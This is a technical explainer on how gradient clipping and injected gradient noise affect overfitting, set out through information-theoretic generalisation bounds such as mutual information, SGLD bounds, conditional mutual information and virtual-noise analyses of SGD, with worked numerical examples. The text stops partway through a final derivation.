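# Gradient clipping and gradient noise as ways to reduce overfitting, and the information-theoretic explanation

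## Overfitting, and what clipping and noise do to a training step

Gradient clipping and gradient noise are small changes to neural network training. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and a vector called the gradient sets the direction and size of each step. Clipping caps the length of that vector, and noise injection adds random numbers to the step. Engineers adopted clipping to keep training from becoming unstable, and statisticians added noise to randomly sample plausible models. Both have since gained a reputation for reducing overfitting, which is when a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new ones.

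### Loss, gap and the training step

A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores how badly a network with weights w handles one example z, such as a photograph with its correct label. The training set S holds n examples, which the theory treats as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The training loss is the average of ℓ over S. The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners estimate it on a test set that training never touched. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two:

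population loss = training loss + generalisation gap

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use this identity to point out that a learning procedure generally cannot minimize both terms on the right at once. A procedure that ignores its training set has an expected gap of zero, but it learns nothing. So a smaller gap is an improvement only if the training loss rises by less than the gap shrinks.

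Nearly all large networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the procedure picks a minibatch of b training examples, computes for each one the gradient gᵢ of its loss with respect to the weights, averages these, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ = (1/b) Σᵢ gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. A training example affects the weights only through its gᵢ, and clipping and noise both act at that point.

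Large networks can memorise their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With the true labels and no explicit safeguard against overfitting, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and kept the network, optimiser and settings the same. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of roughly a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

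The same architecture and training recipe can therefore produce a modest gap or an enormous one, depending on the data, so the size of the network alone cannot explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also turned standard regularisation methods (weight decay, dropout and data augmentation) on and off, and found that these often improved test accuracy but were neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. They did not include clipping or gradient noise in the comparison. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the random-label result and examines how a procedure with so much capacity generalises.

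### Where clipping came from, and where to apply it

Clipping began as a fix for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every time step. Their gradients contain long products of matrices, which can shrink towards zero or explode. In the simplest case, with one weight w, no input and a starting state of 1, the state after 50 steps is w⁵⁰ and its slope with respect to w is 50·w⁴⁹. This slope is about 0.29 at w = 0.9 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1.

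Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, pictured the result as a steep wall at the edge of a wide valley in the loss surface. An ordinary step taken at the wall is proportional to the slope, so it throws the weights clean across the valley. A step of limited length lands back in the smooth region beside the wall, where training can go on. Mikolov had earlier capped each component of the gradient separately; the 2012 version shrinks the whole vector, which preserves its direction:

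clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

‖g‖ is the length (norm) of the gradient and C is a threshold the engineer chooses. Clipping leaves a gradient shorter than C unchanged and shortens a longer one to length C.

Pascanu and colleagues concluded that clipping solves an optimisation problem and does not regularise, because training and test error generally improved together. In their experiments, clipping lowered test loss without reducing overfitting. On the Nottingham music dataset, it cut the training loss from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48, so the gap between them grew from 0.13 to 0.27. The gap also grew on their two other music datasets and on next-character prediction.

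What a clipping rule does to a single training example depends on whether it acts before or after the averaging. There are three versions.

- Minibatch clipping, the original kind, clips the average: g = clip((1/b) Σᵢ gᵢ).
- Per-example clipping clips each example's gradient and then averages: g = (1/b) Σᵢ clip(gᵢ).
- Micro-batch clipping splits the minibatch into m equal groups, clips each group's average gradient ḡⱼ, and averages the results: g = (1/m) Σⱼ clip(ḡⱼ).

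Per-example clipping is best known from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which made it one half of DP-SGD, a training method that provably limits what the weights reveal about any one example. Abadi and colleagues noted that clipping after averaging is usually enough for other purposes. Per-example clipping takes more memory and time, because the hardware has to hold every example's gradient separately instead of a running sum. In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Wang, Thakkar and Mathews, 2023), it slowed the training of a speech recogniser with 600 million weights from 2.03 steps per second to 0.95.

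Micro-batch clipping spread through privacy software largely because it saves memory, according to *Revisit Micro-batch Clipping* (Wang, 2024). The form that adds the least computation is per-core clipping, which treats the examples on each processor as a group. Each processor computes its own average gradient anyway, so clipping it takes almost no extra work. Wang's version also removes the need to choose C by setting the threshold at each step to the norm of the shortest group gradient. Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* that the method is the same as per-example clipping when each group has one example, and only rescales the learning rate when the whole minibatch is one group.

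### One minibatch, four ways

Suppose a network has only two weights and a minibatch has four examples. Three ordinary examples each have the gradient (1, 0). The fourth is an outlier, perhaps a photograph with the wrong label, and its gradient is (0, 20). The clipping threshold is C = 1. Micro-batch clipping splits the minibatch into two pairs, one with two ordinary examples and the other with an ordinary example and the outlier. The outlier's share in the table is the length of its contribution to the final gradient, divided by the summed lengths of all four contributions.

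| Rule | Gradient used in the step | Outlier's share |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.75, 5.00) | 87% |
| Minibatch clipping | (0.15, 0.99) | 87% |
| Micro-batch clipping, pairs | (0.52, 0.50) | 49% |
| Per-example clipping | (0.75, 0.25) | 25% |

Minibatch clipping shortens the step to about a fifth of its length but doesn't change its direction or the outlier's share of it. Because of the outlier, the contribution of each of the three ordinary examples falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Per-example clipping shortens the outlier's gradient to the same length as the others, which it leaves unchanged. When gradients are clipped in pairs, the outlier dominates its own pair, whose average is (0.5, 10) before clipping, but that pair supplies only about half of the update. The ordinary example in that pair loses nine tenths of its influence.

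The per-example rule has two limits. First, it depends only on gradient length, so it limits a rare but correctly labelled photograph just as strictly as a mislabelled one. This is one way clipping can change the direction of the average gradient, which Wang, Thakkar and Mathews warn can hurt a model. Second, the cap applies to each step separately. No example can contribute more than C/b to one averaged gradient, but an example used in a hundred steps can push the model in the same direction a hundred times.

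### Noise added to the step, noise added to the weights, and noise already there

Gradient noise changes the update to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ + ξₜ

where ξₜ is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise stays in the weights, and the next step starts from wherever it left them.

SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and it comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian methods seek a probability distribution over weights given the data, whereas ordinary training looks for the single best-fitting setting. Langevin dynamics, borrowed from physics, samples from such a distribution by combining gradient steps with exactly the right amount of noise. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) made this practical for large datasets by computing each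 gradient on a minibatch. A step of size ε has injected noise of variance ε, while the random choice of minibatch contributes variance (ε/2)²V, where V measures how much the minibatch gradient varies. If V is 1,000, minibatch randomness dominates at ε = 0.01 (0.025 against 0.01), but at ε = 0.0001 the injected noise has 40 times the variance. As the steps shrink, the procedure shifts from ordinary optimisation to sampling. Welling and Teh said this gives "in-built protection against overfitting", because the weights keep moving among settings that fit reasonably well instead of settling on one. They argued for this from Bayesian principles and tried the method on small models, including a logistic regression with 123 input features.

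The minibatch randomness in that calculation is present in all SGD and differs from injected noise. Suppose the four examples above were the entire training set and each step used two of them. Half the time the average gradient would be (1, 0), and half the time (0.5, 10). The fluctuation is almost entirely along the outlier's direction, and its size depends on the data. Injected Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction and does not depend on the examples. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD's own fluctuations would act like Langevin noise if and only if their covariance stayed constant during training and was equal in all directions. The example does not meet this condition because its fluctuations are much larger in one direction than the other.

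Weight perturbation, a third use of randomness, adds random noise δ to the weights w, computes the loss or gradient at w + δ, and then updates the original w, so the noise never accumulates. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, minimise a blend of the loss at w and the average loss at several noisy copies of w. This favours flat regions of the loss surface. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, noise of standard deviation σ raises the average loss by aσ²/2 for each weight. At their σ = 0.03, the increase is 0.45 in a sharp valley with a = 1,000 and 0.0045 in a shallow one with a = 10.

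### How much the weights reveal

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity tells about another. For the training set S and the trained weights W it is

I(S;W) = Σ p(s,w) · ln( p(s,w) / (p(s) p(w)) )

where the sum runs over all possible pairs, p(s,w) is the probability of getting that training set and those weights together, and the logarithm makes the unit the nat. (For continuous weights an integral replaces the sum.) The value is zero exactly when S and W are independent.

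Suppose there are two equally likely training sets, A and B, and training ends in one of two weight settings. If a coin toss unrelated to the data picks the setting, I(S;W) = 0. If A always leads to the first setting and B to the second, the weights identify the training set and I(S;W) = ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If A leads to the first setting and B to the second only three times in four, the two matching pairs each have probability 0.375 and the other two 0.125. Under independence every pair would have probability 0.25, so the formula gives 0.75 · ln 1.5 + 0.25 · ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats.

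The same arithmetic applies to the four-example step. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the fourth example is the outlier or one that the network already fits perfectly, with gradient zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and no clipping, the outlier shifts the second weight by 0.5, or five standard deviations of the noise. The updated weights then carry about 0.68 nats of information about the coin flip, nearly the maximum. Per-example clipping cuts the shift to 0.025, a quarter of a standard deviation, and the information to about 0.008 nats. Minibatch clipping cuts the information to about 0.14 nats. It doesn't change the outlier's share of the step, but it shortens the whole step enough for the noise to obscure much of the difference. Without noise, the updated weights would fully reveal the coin flip in all three cases, because even a tiny shift would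 be detectable.

The random-label network is an extreme case. To reproduce 50,000 labels drawn at random from ten categories, its weights must contain at least 50,000 · ln 10 ≈ 115,000 nats of information about the training set, none of which helps it classify a new photograph.

Xu and Raginsky's general idea is that a learning algorithm overfits less when it can extract less information from its dataset, and they proved that a small I(S;W) implies a small expected gap. Applied to clipping and noise, the claim is that clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights and noise blurs the remaining movement, so the trained weights carry less information about particular examples and show a smaller gap. This explains what happens in practice only if clipping and noise, at the strengths people use, lower the information enough to matter, and if the lower information is the reason for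 the better test results. Those results could instead come from the easier optimisation that Pascanu and colleagues had in mind.

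## Proofs for training with added noise

The theorem that links information to overfitting grew out of a problem in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, considered an analyst who measures the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people, correlates each gene with weight change and reports the strongest correlation. This correlation tends to be too high, because picking the strongest one favours genes whose estimates are high by chance. Russo and Zou proved that, on average, the overestimate is at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the random error in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates.

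Suppose none of the 2,000 genes had any real effect and the errors were independent Gaussian numbers. If an analyst always picks the gene with the largest measured effect, I = ln 2000, or 7.6 nats, which limits the average exaggeration to 3.9 standard deviations. The actual average is about 3.4. If the analyst instead picks at random among the twenty largest, I = ln 100 and the limit drops to 3.0. So the idea that randomness in a choice reduces overfitting was part of this theory from the start.

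### From information to the gap

Training a network is also a selection. Out of a vast number of possible weight settings it picks one that does well on the training set, partly by luck. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to this case, where the possible settings are infinite in number:

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2R² · I(S;W) / n )

The expectation averages over training sets and over the randomness in training, so a single run can have a larger gap. R describes how widely the loss varies from one example to another. The loss U on a random example must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that ln E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²R²/2 for every number λ. Roughly, extreme losses must be no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Any loss that stays between a and b satisfies this with R = (b − a)/2. The error rate scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, so its R is 0.5.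 Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is smoother and has no upper limit, but the theorem can still limit their gap in error rate because the loss used to measure the gap can differ from the loss used for training.

The proof is short. Here it is with the gap itself as the quantity to compare.

1. Imagine that the trained weights W meet an independent training set S′ that played no part in producing them. Let f(s, w) be the population loss of w minus its average loss on s. For the real pair (S, W), the expected value of f is the expected gap, G. For the imaginary pair (S′, W) it is zero, because S′ is fresh data.
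2. Mutual information measures how far the distribution of the real pair is from that of the imaginary pair. A classical formula by Donsker and Varadhan then gives, for every λ, I(S;W) ≥ λG − ln E[exp(λ f(S′, W))].
3. For any fixed w, f is an average of n independent terms, so its sub-Gaussian constant is R/√n instead of R. The last term in step 2 is therefore at most λ²R²/(2n).
4. This leaves I(S;W) ≥ λG − λ²R²/(2n). The right-hand side is largest at λ = nG/R², where it equals nG²/(2R²). Solving for G gives the theorem.

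Step 4 also gives a lower limit on the information that the weights contain about the training set. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples with random labels had a gap of 0.90 between its training and test error rates. A training procedure with that gap on average must store at least 50,000 · 0.90² / (2 · 0.25) = 81,000 nats about the training set in the weights, which is consistent with the minimum of 115,000 calculated earlier.

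Xu and Raginsky also looked for the procedure that minimises training loss plus I(S;W)/β, where β sets how much fitting matters relative to information. They replaced the information with an upper bound that does not depend on the unknown data distribution, and the solution was the Gibbs algorithm. It draws weights with probability proportional to Q(w) · exp(−β · training loss), where Q is a prior over weights, chosen before seeing the data. Langevin dynamics samples from distributions of this form, with β as the inverse temperature. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap of the Gibbs algorithm is at most β/(2n). At n = 50,000, a β of 224 (the square root of n) keeps the gap below 0.0023, but the weights then fit the data only loosely. A Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Welling and Teh wanted to sample, has β = n, which gives a bound of 0.5.

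### Adding up the noisy steps

Nobody can compute I(S;W) for a real network, since it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. In *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) derived an upper bound on it that depends only on the settings of the training run. They studied SGLD-type updates, which add noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d weights. They assumed that the norm of the gradient gₜ never exceeds a constant L and that the choice of examples for each minibatch doesn't depend on the weights so far. The loss can have any shape.

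First, the final weights W are the end of a path w₁, w₂, …, w_T. The whole path contains at least as much information about the training set S as its end does, so I(S;W) is at most I(S; w₁, w₂, …, w_T).

Second, the chain rule of mutual information splits the path's information about the training data into one term per step. The term for step t is the information wₜ adds once wₜ₋₁ is known. Earlier weights make no difference, because the update at step t depends on them only through wₜ₋₁.

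Third, each step works like a noisy communication line, which engineers call a Gaussian channel. The minibatch sends a vector ηgₜ of length at most ηL, and the noise corrupts it. The mean squared length of the result is at most η²L² + dσ². A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean squared length, so subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves at most

(d/2) · ln(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) ≤ η²L²/(2σ²)

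nats per step. Over T steps this comes to at most Tη²L²/(2σ²), and the Xu and Raginsky theorem turns it into

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (RηL/σ) · √(T/n)

The limit L is hard to find for an ordinary neural network. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, point out that it would be prohibitively large, and in some cases infinite. Clipping solves this problem by limiting every gradient used in the update to a threshold length C, so L = C for any network and data. Pensia and colleagues already had clipped gradients in mind when they wrote their update.

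The clipping threshold C and the noise σ enter the bound only through the ratio C/σ, so halving C lowers the bound as much as doubling σ. The bound also depends on the learning rate η. If nearly every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling η gives almost the same algorithm and leaves the bound unchanged.

All three clipping rules satisfy the condition, because an average of vectors of length at most C also has length at most C. The bound therefore does not depend on what happens inside the minibatch. In the coin-flip example, at η = 0.1, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, one step revealed about 0.14 nats of information on the outlier under minibatch clipping and 0.008 under per-example clipping. The limit η²C²/(2σ²) is 0.5 nats for both.

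### What the bound gives, and what the noise costs

With the same settings, n = 50,000 training examples and the error rate as the loss, R = 0.5. After 1,000 steps the weights contain at most 500 nats of information about the training data, so the expected gap is at most √(2 · 0.25 · 500 / 50,000) ≈ 0.07. Halving C to 0.5 lowers the information limit to 125 nats and the bound on the gap to about 0.035.

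With minibatches of 128, however, 1,000 steps is fewer than three passes through the data. After 100,000 steps, or 256 passes, the limits at C = 1 are 50,000 nats and a gap of 0.71. At 200,000 steps the limit on the gap reaches 1, which rules nothing out because error rates can't differ by more than 1. Pensia and colleagues slow this growth by shrinking the steps. With ηₜ = c/t and σₜ = √ηₜ, the limit on the gap becomes RL√(c ln T + c)/√n, or 0.008 after 100,000 steps if c = 1. At step 1,000, though, the gradient moves the weight vector by at most 0.001, while the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.03.

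The noise is a much bigger problem in large networks. For a network with d weights, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is about σ√d, so at σ = 0.1 and a million weights it is about 100. The clipped gradient step is at most 0.1 long, so each update would move the weights at least a thousand times farther in a random direction than the gradient moves them.

Pensia and colleagues worked out what this does to the training loss when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Averaged over the path, the weights end up with a training loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

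G²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + dσ²/(2η)

where G here is the largest possible distance from the starting point to the best weights. The last term is the cost of the noise, and in this example it is 50,000. For comparison, a ten-way classifier that guesses has a cross-entropy of 2.3. To bring the term down to 0.1, σ would have to fall to about 0.00014. One step could then carry some 200,000 nats, even by the tighter logarithmic formula, and the limit on the gap would pass 1 immediately. This is a worst-case calculation, and a real network may put up with more noise than it suggests. Still, the two noise levels differ by a factor of 700.

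SGLD in its usual form adds very little noise, with standard deviation σ = √(2η/β). Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) note in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* that practitioners often let β grow in proportion to n. The n in the bound then cancels, so more data no longer lowers the bound. At β = n and η = 0.1, σ is 0.002 and the bound after 1,000 steps is 3.5.

Without noise, I(S;W) is infinite, according to Pensia and colleagues, so a bound based on it guarantees nothing. Training must therefore actually add noise, at a strength fixed in advance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) describes this requirement as a major downside of SGLD. One response is to add noise only in the proof (virtual noise), and the other is to find where Pensia's argument overcounts.

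### Counting one example at a time

The generalisation gap is an average over training examples. For each example Zᵢ, it compares the loss on a fresh example with the loss on Zᵢ. Bu and colleagues therefore applied Xu and Raginsky's inequality to each example separately, as if it were a training set of size one:

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2R² · I(W;Zᵢ) )

This limit is never larger than the original. Since the examples are independent, the separate quantities I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(S;W).

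The information that the weights share with a single example can be much smaller than I(S;W). Suppose a model has one weight, which estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, and training sets it to the average of 100 examples. The average is an exact function of the data, so I(S;W) is infinite. But a single example shares only ½ ln(100/99) ≈ 0.005 nats with the average, because the other 99 examples obscure its contribution much as added noise would. With a version of the theorem that suits squared error, Bu and colleagues' formula limits the gap to 0.14, while the true gap is 0.02. The limit shrinks as 1/√n and the true gap as 1/n, so the ratio between them grows with more data.

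Single-example information, I(W;Zᵢ), can also be estimated, at least for tiny models. Bu and colleagues did this by training a two-weight classifier on 5,000 independent datasets. The resulting limit fell as the training set grew, much as the measured gap did. The same method fails for I(S;W) because the dimension of S grows with n.

For SGLD, the single-example bound counts an example only at the steps that use it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the information at any one step does not improve substantially. If the learning rate and noise are constant and each of K passes uses every example once, one example per step, the Pensia bound and the single-example bound both come to (RηL/σ)√K. The single-example bound is better when the steps shrink, because Pensia's bound includes the large early steps in full, whereas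 in Bu and colleagues' version each large step affects only the one example it used. Bu and colleagues calculate an improvement of about √(ln n) for the schedule ηₜ = c/t. With 50,000 examples, ten passes and c = 1, the number that multiplies RL/√n falls from about 3.8 to 2.8.

### Forecasting the next step

Negrea and colleagues found a larger source of slack in the bound. Mutual information is hard to compute, but it is never more than the average relative entropy between the distribution of the weights given the data and any reference distribution. A reference that predicts the weights well gives a tight bound. Pensia's η²L²/(2σ²) comes from a very crude reference, in which the next weights are the current weights plus noise, with no gradient step.

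A better reference predicts the gradient. Suppose a forecaster knows which examples go into each minibatch and has seen every training example except one, chosen at random. If the missing example is not in the minibatch, the forecaster can compute the update exactly, apart from the noise, and the step adds nothing to the bound. If it is in the minibatch, the forecaster uses the average gradient of the other examples in place of the missing one, and the step adds an amount proportional to the squared error of the prediction. Negrea and colleagues call this error the incoherence of the gradients. It is large when the examples' gradients differ widely and zero when they are identical, even if the gradients themselves are large.

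For the minibatch of three ordinary examples and one outlier, a forecaster who lacks the outlier predicts an average gradient of (1, 0). Without clipping, the true average is (0.75, 5.00), so the forecast is off by 5.0. If training clips each example's gradient at C = 1, the true average is (0.75, 0.25), and the forecast is off by only 0.35. Bounds of this type, unlike Pensia's bound, therefore account for how clipping changes individual examples' gradients.

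In experiments with several datasets and network architectures, Negrea and colleagues found that the squared forecast errors were between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms. Because the bound contains a square root, replacing the norms with the errors would tighten an otherwise identical formula by a factor of 10 to 100. The bound also no longer requires a limit L that holds for all weights and all data. But it is still tightest when the learning rate is small and the noise strong, and Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that a very low training error would then be difficult to reach.

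### Ghost examples and conditional information

Another weakness is that mutual information can be infinite even when overfitting is limited. An example made of continuous measurements contains infinitely many nats, so a model that stored one training example exactly and learned nothing else would have infinite I(S;W), although it could overfit on only that one example out of n.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, introduced a different measure of what the weights reveal. They draw 2n examples, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other is a "ghost" example, which is not used in training. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the number of nats that the trained weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. Each toss holds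 ln 2 nats, so the CMI can never exceed n ln 2. A model that stores k examples and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2 · CMI/n). If a model stores 500 of its 50,000 training examples, its CMI is 347 nats and the limit is 0.12. This limit is finite but loose, since 500 memorised examples can cause a gap of only 0.01. Steinke and Zakynthinou also proved that the expected population loss is at most twice the expected training loss plus 3 · CMI/n. For a model with the same CMI and close to zero training loss, this limits the expected population loss to about 0.02. The second bound matters for large networks because they often fit their training data almost perfectly.

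CMI is also related to membership attacks, in which an attacker with a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training set. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* that a low CMI limits how often any such attacker can identify the whole training set from the pairs. They also proved that CMI is never larger than I(S;W), although the simplest CMI bound has a constant twice as large as the I(S;W) bound.

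Their bound for Langevin dynamics with gradients over the full training set combines all of these ideas. This time the forecaster knows every training example but one, and for that one it has two candidates, the real example and its ghost. At first it can't tell which is real, so it predicts a blend of their two gradients. As training goes on, the path of the weights reveals the real example. Once the forecaster is sure, every later forecast is exact and the bound stops growing. If the two gradients are very different, they add more to the bound at first, but the forecaster also identifies the real example sooner.

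Haghifam and colleagues compared this bound with two others on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks learned despite the noise, finishing with training errors between 2.6% and 9.4%. All figures in the table are differences in error rate.

| Data and network | Measured gap | Bound from gradient norms | Negrea and colleagues | Haghifam and colleagues |
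|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.55% | 245% | 21% | 17% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.88% | 600% | 68% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3.7% | 599% | 83% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 33% | 20,754% | 4,113% | 72% |

A limit above 100% rules out nothing, so the conditional bound is the only one of the three that is informative in every row. It also ranks the four cases correctly. It is far too large when the measured gap is small. For the fully connected network on MNIST, for example, it is about 50 times too large. On CIFAR-10 it is only about twice the measured gap, but that gap is 33%, so a bound that levels off below 100% could be at most about three times as large. The forecaster's remaining uncertainty on CIFAR-10 was almost zero after 600 steps. Work on tighter versions continues, for example in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*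 (2026).

### Information that fades

Pensia's proof begins by replacing the final weights with the whole path, which is another source of overcounting. The path includes every intermediate position, but a person who receives only the finished network cannot see them, and later noise obscures the effect of early steps. Suppose an example shifts one weight by 0.1 in a step whose noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. This shift can reveal at most 0.5 nats. After 99 more steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, so the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation and can reveal at most 0.005 nats. This calculation ignores that the same example shifts the weights again in the next pass, and that later gradients depend on the weights, so they may amplify the early shift or shrink it.

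*Learning While Dissipating Information* (2021) accounts for this fading in a bound for SGLD. The proof uses strong data processing inequalities, which give the minimum amount of information lost when a signal passes through a noisy channel. The bound also uses the variance of the gradients instead of their length. This variance is closely related to Negrea and colleagues' incoherence. In numerical experiments, the bound could predict how the true gap behaved.

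Fading can make the bound much tighter. If each step added at most 0.5 nats and every later step preserved 99% of the total, the weights could never hold more than 50 nats. For 50,000 examples, that would limit the gap to 0.022 however long training ran, whereas Pensia's bound rises from 0.07 after a thousand steps to 0.71 after a hundred thousand.

The fading may not happen at a constant rate if the weights can move arbitrarily far, because the differences between two possible paths can then grow along with the noise. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) proves bounds that do not grow with the number of steps by assuming that the loss is smooth and dissipative. A dissipative loss rises steeply enough far from the origin that gradient steps pull distant weights back. The paper also covers the case where the same loss is used for training and for measuring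 the gap. Earlier information-theoretic proofs had struggled with this case because nobody knew how often SGLD would produce extreme losses.

Cross-entropy is generally not dissipative, since a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step, adds the pull toward zero that dissipativity requires. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of the models behind many image generators, analyses noisy SGD with the factor 1 − aη. Its reference distribution comes from a process with the same decay and noise but no data. The standard deviation of each weight in that process stays at or below √(2/(βa)), however long training lasts.

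## Proofs for ordinary training, with noise that exists only in the analysis

Nearly all large networks are trained without added noise, and I(S;W) can then be infinite. If training starts from fixed weights and takes the examples in a fixed order, the training set determines the final weights exactly. Two training sets that differ only in the tenth decimal place of one measurement will usually lead to slightly different weights, so the exact weights are enough to tell the two sets apart. When the data are continuous, this makes I(S;W) infinite. It stays infinite if the examples are shuffled, because a training set has finitely many orders and therefore finitely many possible final weights.

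Random starting weights limit I(S;W) only for a while. One example is a model with one weight w, the loss (w − z)²/2 and 100 training examples of variance 1. Gradient descent on the whole training set at η = 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the average of the data at each step. If the starting weight comes from a Gaussian with variance 1, the trained weight contains about 8 nats of information about the training set after 100 steps and 103 nats after 1,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the weight moves by about 0.00003. The extra nats are in decimal places too small to affect predictions, so this growth in I(S;W) does not reflect overfitting.

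### A shadow path

Neu and colleagues dealt with the problem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* by blurring those decimal places in the proof and leaving training alone. Beside the real path of the weights they imagine a shadow path:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − η gₜ + ξₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient that SGD computes at the real weights wₜ, and ξₜ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Both paths start at the same weights, so the shadow weights always equal the real weights plus all the virtual noise added so far. Unlike the noise in SGLD, virtual noise never affects the next gradient, and nobody has to run the shadow path.

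The gap that matters is still that of the real weights, which differs from the gap of the shadow weights by a correction:

gap of real weights = gap of shadow weights + (rise in training loss − rise in population loss)

Each rise is the average increase in loss when the virtual noise moves the final weights from the real path to the shadow path. The shadow weights contain a finite amount of information about the training set, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds their generalization gap.

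To limit that information, Neu and colleagues followed Pensia's proof and added up one contribution per step. Each contribution depends on how well a forecaster who sees only the shadow path can predict the next update. The forecast goes wrong in two ways. The minibatch gradient differs from the population gradient, which is the average gradient over all possible examples. The forecaster also doesn't know the real weights and evaluates the population gradient in the wrong place, which gets worse as virtual noise accumulates. If Vₜ is the expected squared size of the first error and Γₜ that of the second, the theorem is

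|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( (4R²/n) · Σₜ (η²/σ²)(Vₜ + Γₜ) ) + |rise in training loss − rise in population loss|

The bound holds for every σ at once, so after training a researcher can pick the σ that gives the lowest bound, which SGLD does not allow. The virtual noise and the learning rates still cannot depend on how the run goes, which rules out lowering the learning rate whenever progress stalls.

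Noise raises the training loss in SGLD, while in the analysis of ordinary SGD it increases Γₜ and the last term of the bound. Neu and colleagues think well-tuned SGLD could plausibly reach a lower population loss than SGD, but they consider the tuning prohibitively complex.

The theorem is weak at realistic settings. For one pass through the data with small minibatches and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, its bound doesn't shrink as the data grow. With a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the bound shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. The bound also improves with larger minibatches, although in practice these often generalise worse. Neu and colleagues write of the terms in their bound that "it is entirely unclear if they are actually the right quantities". They add that the theorem doesn't explain why SGD would follow a path on which these terms are small.

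### A trajectory term and a flatness term

Wang and Mao removed Γₜ by giving the forecaster a simpler job. Their forecaster always predicts the same vector, the average gradient over all examples and all training runs, whatever the current weights are. Not knowing the real weights then does no harm. In exchange, Vₜ becomes the gradient dispersion around this overall average. That was much larger than Neu's version early in their training runs, but almost the same later on. Their theorem, for a network with d weights, is

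|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √( (R²d/n) · Σₜ ln(1 + η²Vₜ/(dσ²)) ) + |rise in training loss − rise in population loss|

The square root is called the trajectory term because it adds up contributions along the training path. The rest is called the flatness term because it depends on the shape of the loss surface where the path ended. Stronger virtual noise lowers the trajectory term and usually raises the flatness term. The best compromise between the two can be found in four steps.

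1. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the trajectory term is at most A/σ, with A = √( (R²/n) · Σₜ η²Vₜ ).
2. Suppose that the noise does not lower the population loss on average. The rise in population loss is then zero or positive, and subtracting it could only help, so it can go. Only the rise in training loss remains.
3. After T steps each shadow weight has accumulated noise of variance Tσ². For small noise, the loss rises by half the variance times the curvature for each weight, so the flatness term is about Bσ², with B = (T/2) · Tr(H). Tr(H), the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, is the curvature summed over all the weights.
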